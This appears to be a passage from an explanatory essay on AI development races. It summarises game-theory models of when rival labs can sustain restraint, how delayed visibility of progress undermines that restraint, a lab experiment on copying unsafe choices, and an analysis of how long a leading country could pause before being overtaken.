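In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but once it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

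Suppose that developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow by 20% a year, while a rival doing the same reduces that growth by 10 points. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep pace with it, their profits each grow by 5% a year at no risk. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes. There are three cases, if the risk of disaster is the same every year once the firms have gone beyond the safe level:

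| Yearly risk of disaster when firms race | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| Between 5% and 10% | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 10% | Only restraint |

Below 5%, the extra growth from racing is worth the risk even when both firms race, so neither would keep a promise to hold back. Between 5% and 10%, both firms are better off holding back, and each can enforce the agreement by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. A firm that breaks the agreement gains almost nothing, because its rival reacts before it can build a lead. Above 10%, a firm that is ahead would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would keep racing, so constant racing by both can't last.

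If α is the growth a firm gets from developing at full speed, β the growth it loses when its rival develops at full speed, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both, because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%.

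This result qualifies the claim that voluntary restraint always unravels. A car insurer that takes a rival's safe drivers loses nothing when the rival's pool collapses. An AI developer that provokes a race may itself suffer from the resulting disaster, and can foresee that its competitor will speed up too. Wilson's insurers similarly hold back because they expect a rival's response to spoil their gains. The outcome depends on whether developers believe AI is dangerous enough to threaten their own profits, and whether they can see what their rivals are doing.

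Restraint can still fail, though. In the middle range, a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well, even though both would prefer to slow down. A public commitment like the accord might help change that expectation if it covered speed. Both firms may also prefer to keep racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

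In Gan's model, labs race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't race forever when the risk is high. One reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. The other is that only the most advanced firm creates danger in their model, so a leader can remove a lot of it by slowing down alone, at least until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, the other two labs remain dangerous however far behind they are. Neither assumption is clearly right for AI, because a more capable model may be more dangerous, but a careless company can cause a disaster without being in the lead.

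### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also examine what happens if a rival can see a firm's progress only after a delay. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out.

In the same example, suppose the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is 6%, restraint can last only if a firm's progress becomes visible within about two years. If the risk is 5.5%, the limit is about one year. AI companies can grow much faster than the firms in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, the two-year limit would shrink to about two and a half months.

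When the risk is above the upper boundary, restraint can survive any delay. But racing then becomes possible at every level of risk, although under a weaker test of stability. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger much by slowing down, because the rival will go ahead anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could reveal hidden progress sooner. The accord's auditors could do this as well as check that controls work, but only if they were allowed to tell rivals, or a body that rivals trust, how capable each company's unreleased models were. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report show how hard such disclosure may be.

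### An experiment on falling behind

Theories of racing assume that people respond to their rivals in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

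Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices either.

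The clearest other pattern they found, in 2,888 choices from the second round onward, was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were 84 to 90% higher, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% in one model and 21% in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only barely. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. These analyses were not planned in advance, so another experiment would need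 to confirm the results.

The copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that rivals respond to each other, and suggests that one developer's recklessness can spread. Caution may spread in the same way. But players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt both sides. Ordinary participants may also behave differently from executives who have investors, advisers and months to decide.

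### How long a leader can pause

Even a common rule for American companies would leave out their foreign rivals. A few days after the accord, The Star reported that the president did not want to cooperate with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a leading country could pause before another overtook it.

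In his main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. It takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and as the gap closes, there is less left to learn and the follower has to rely more on its own research. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

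The 12-month figure is an input to the model, again based on the AI Futures Project's example, so it isn't independent evidence that a leader could safely wait that long. The figures are also about countries, whereas competing American companies may learn from one another faster because they hire each other's staff. The best of these companies seem to be much less than six months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up only part of a 4.4-month margin, but Anthropic may not have had a margin that large.

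During an agreed pause, each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes. The time available shrinks because both keep adding computing power. In the example, a follower that could have caught up in 12 months at the start of the pause could do so in 5.7 months two years later. The two sides then need more monitoring to discourage cheating, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefit to them.

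In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the two countries also commit to matching amounts of safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable to both.
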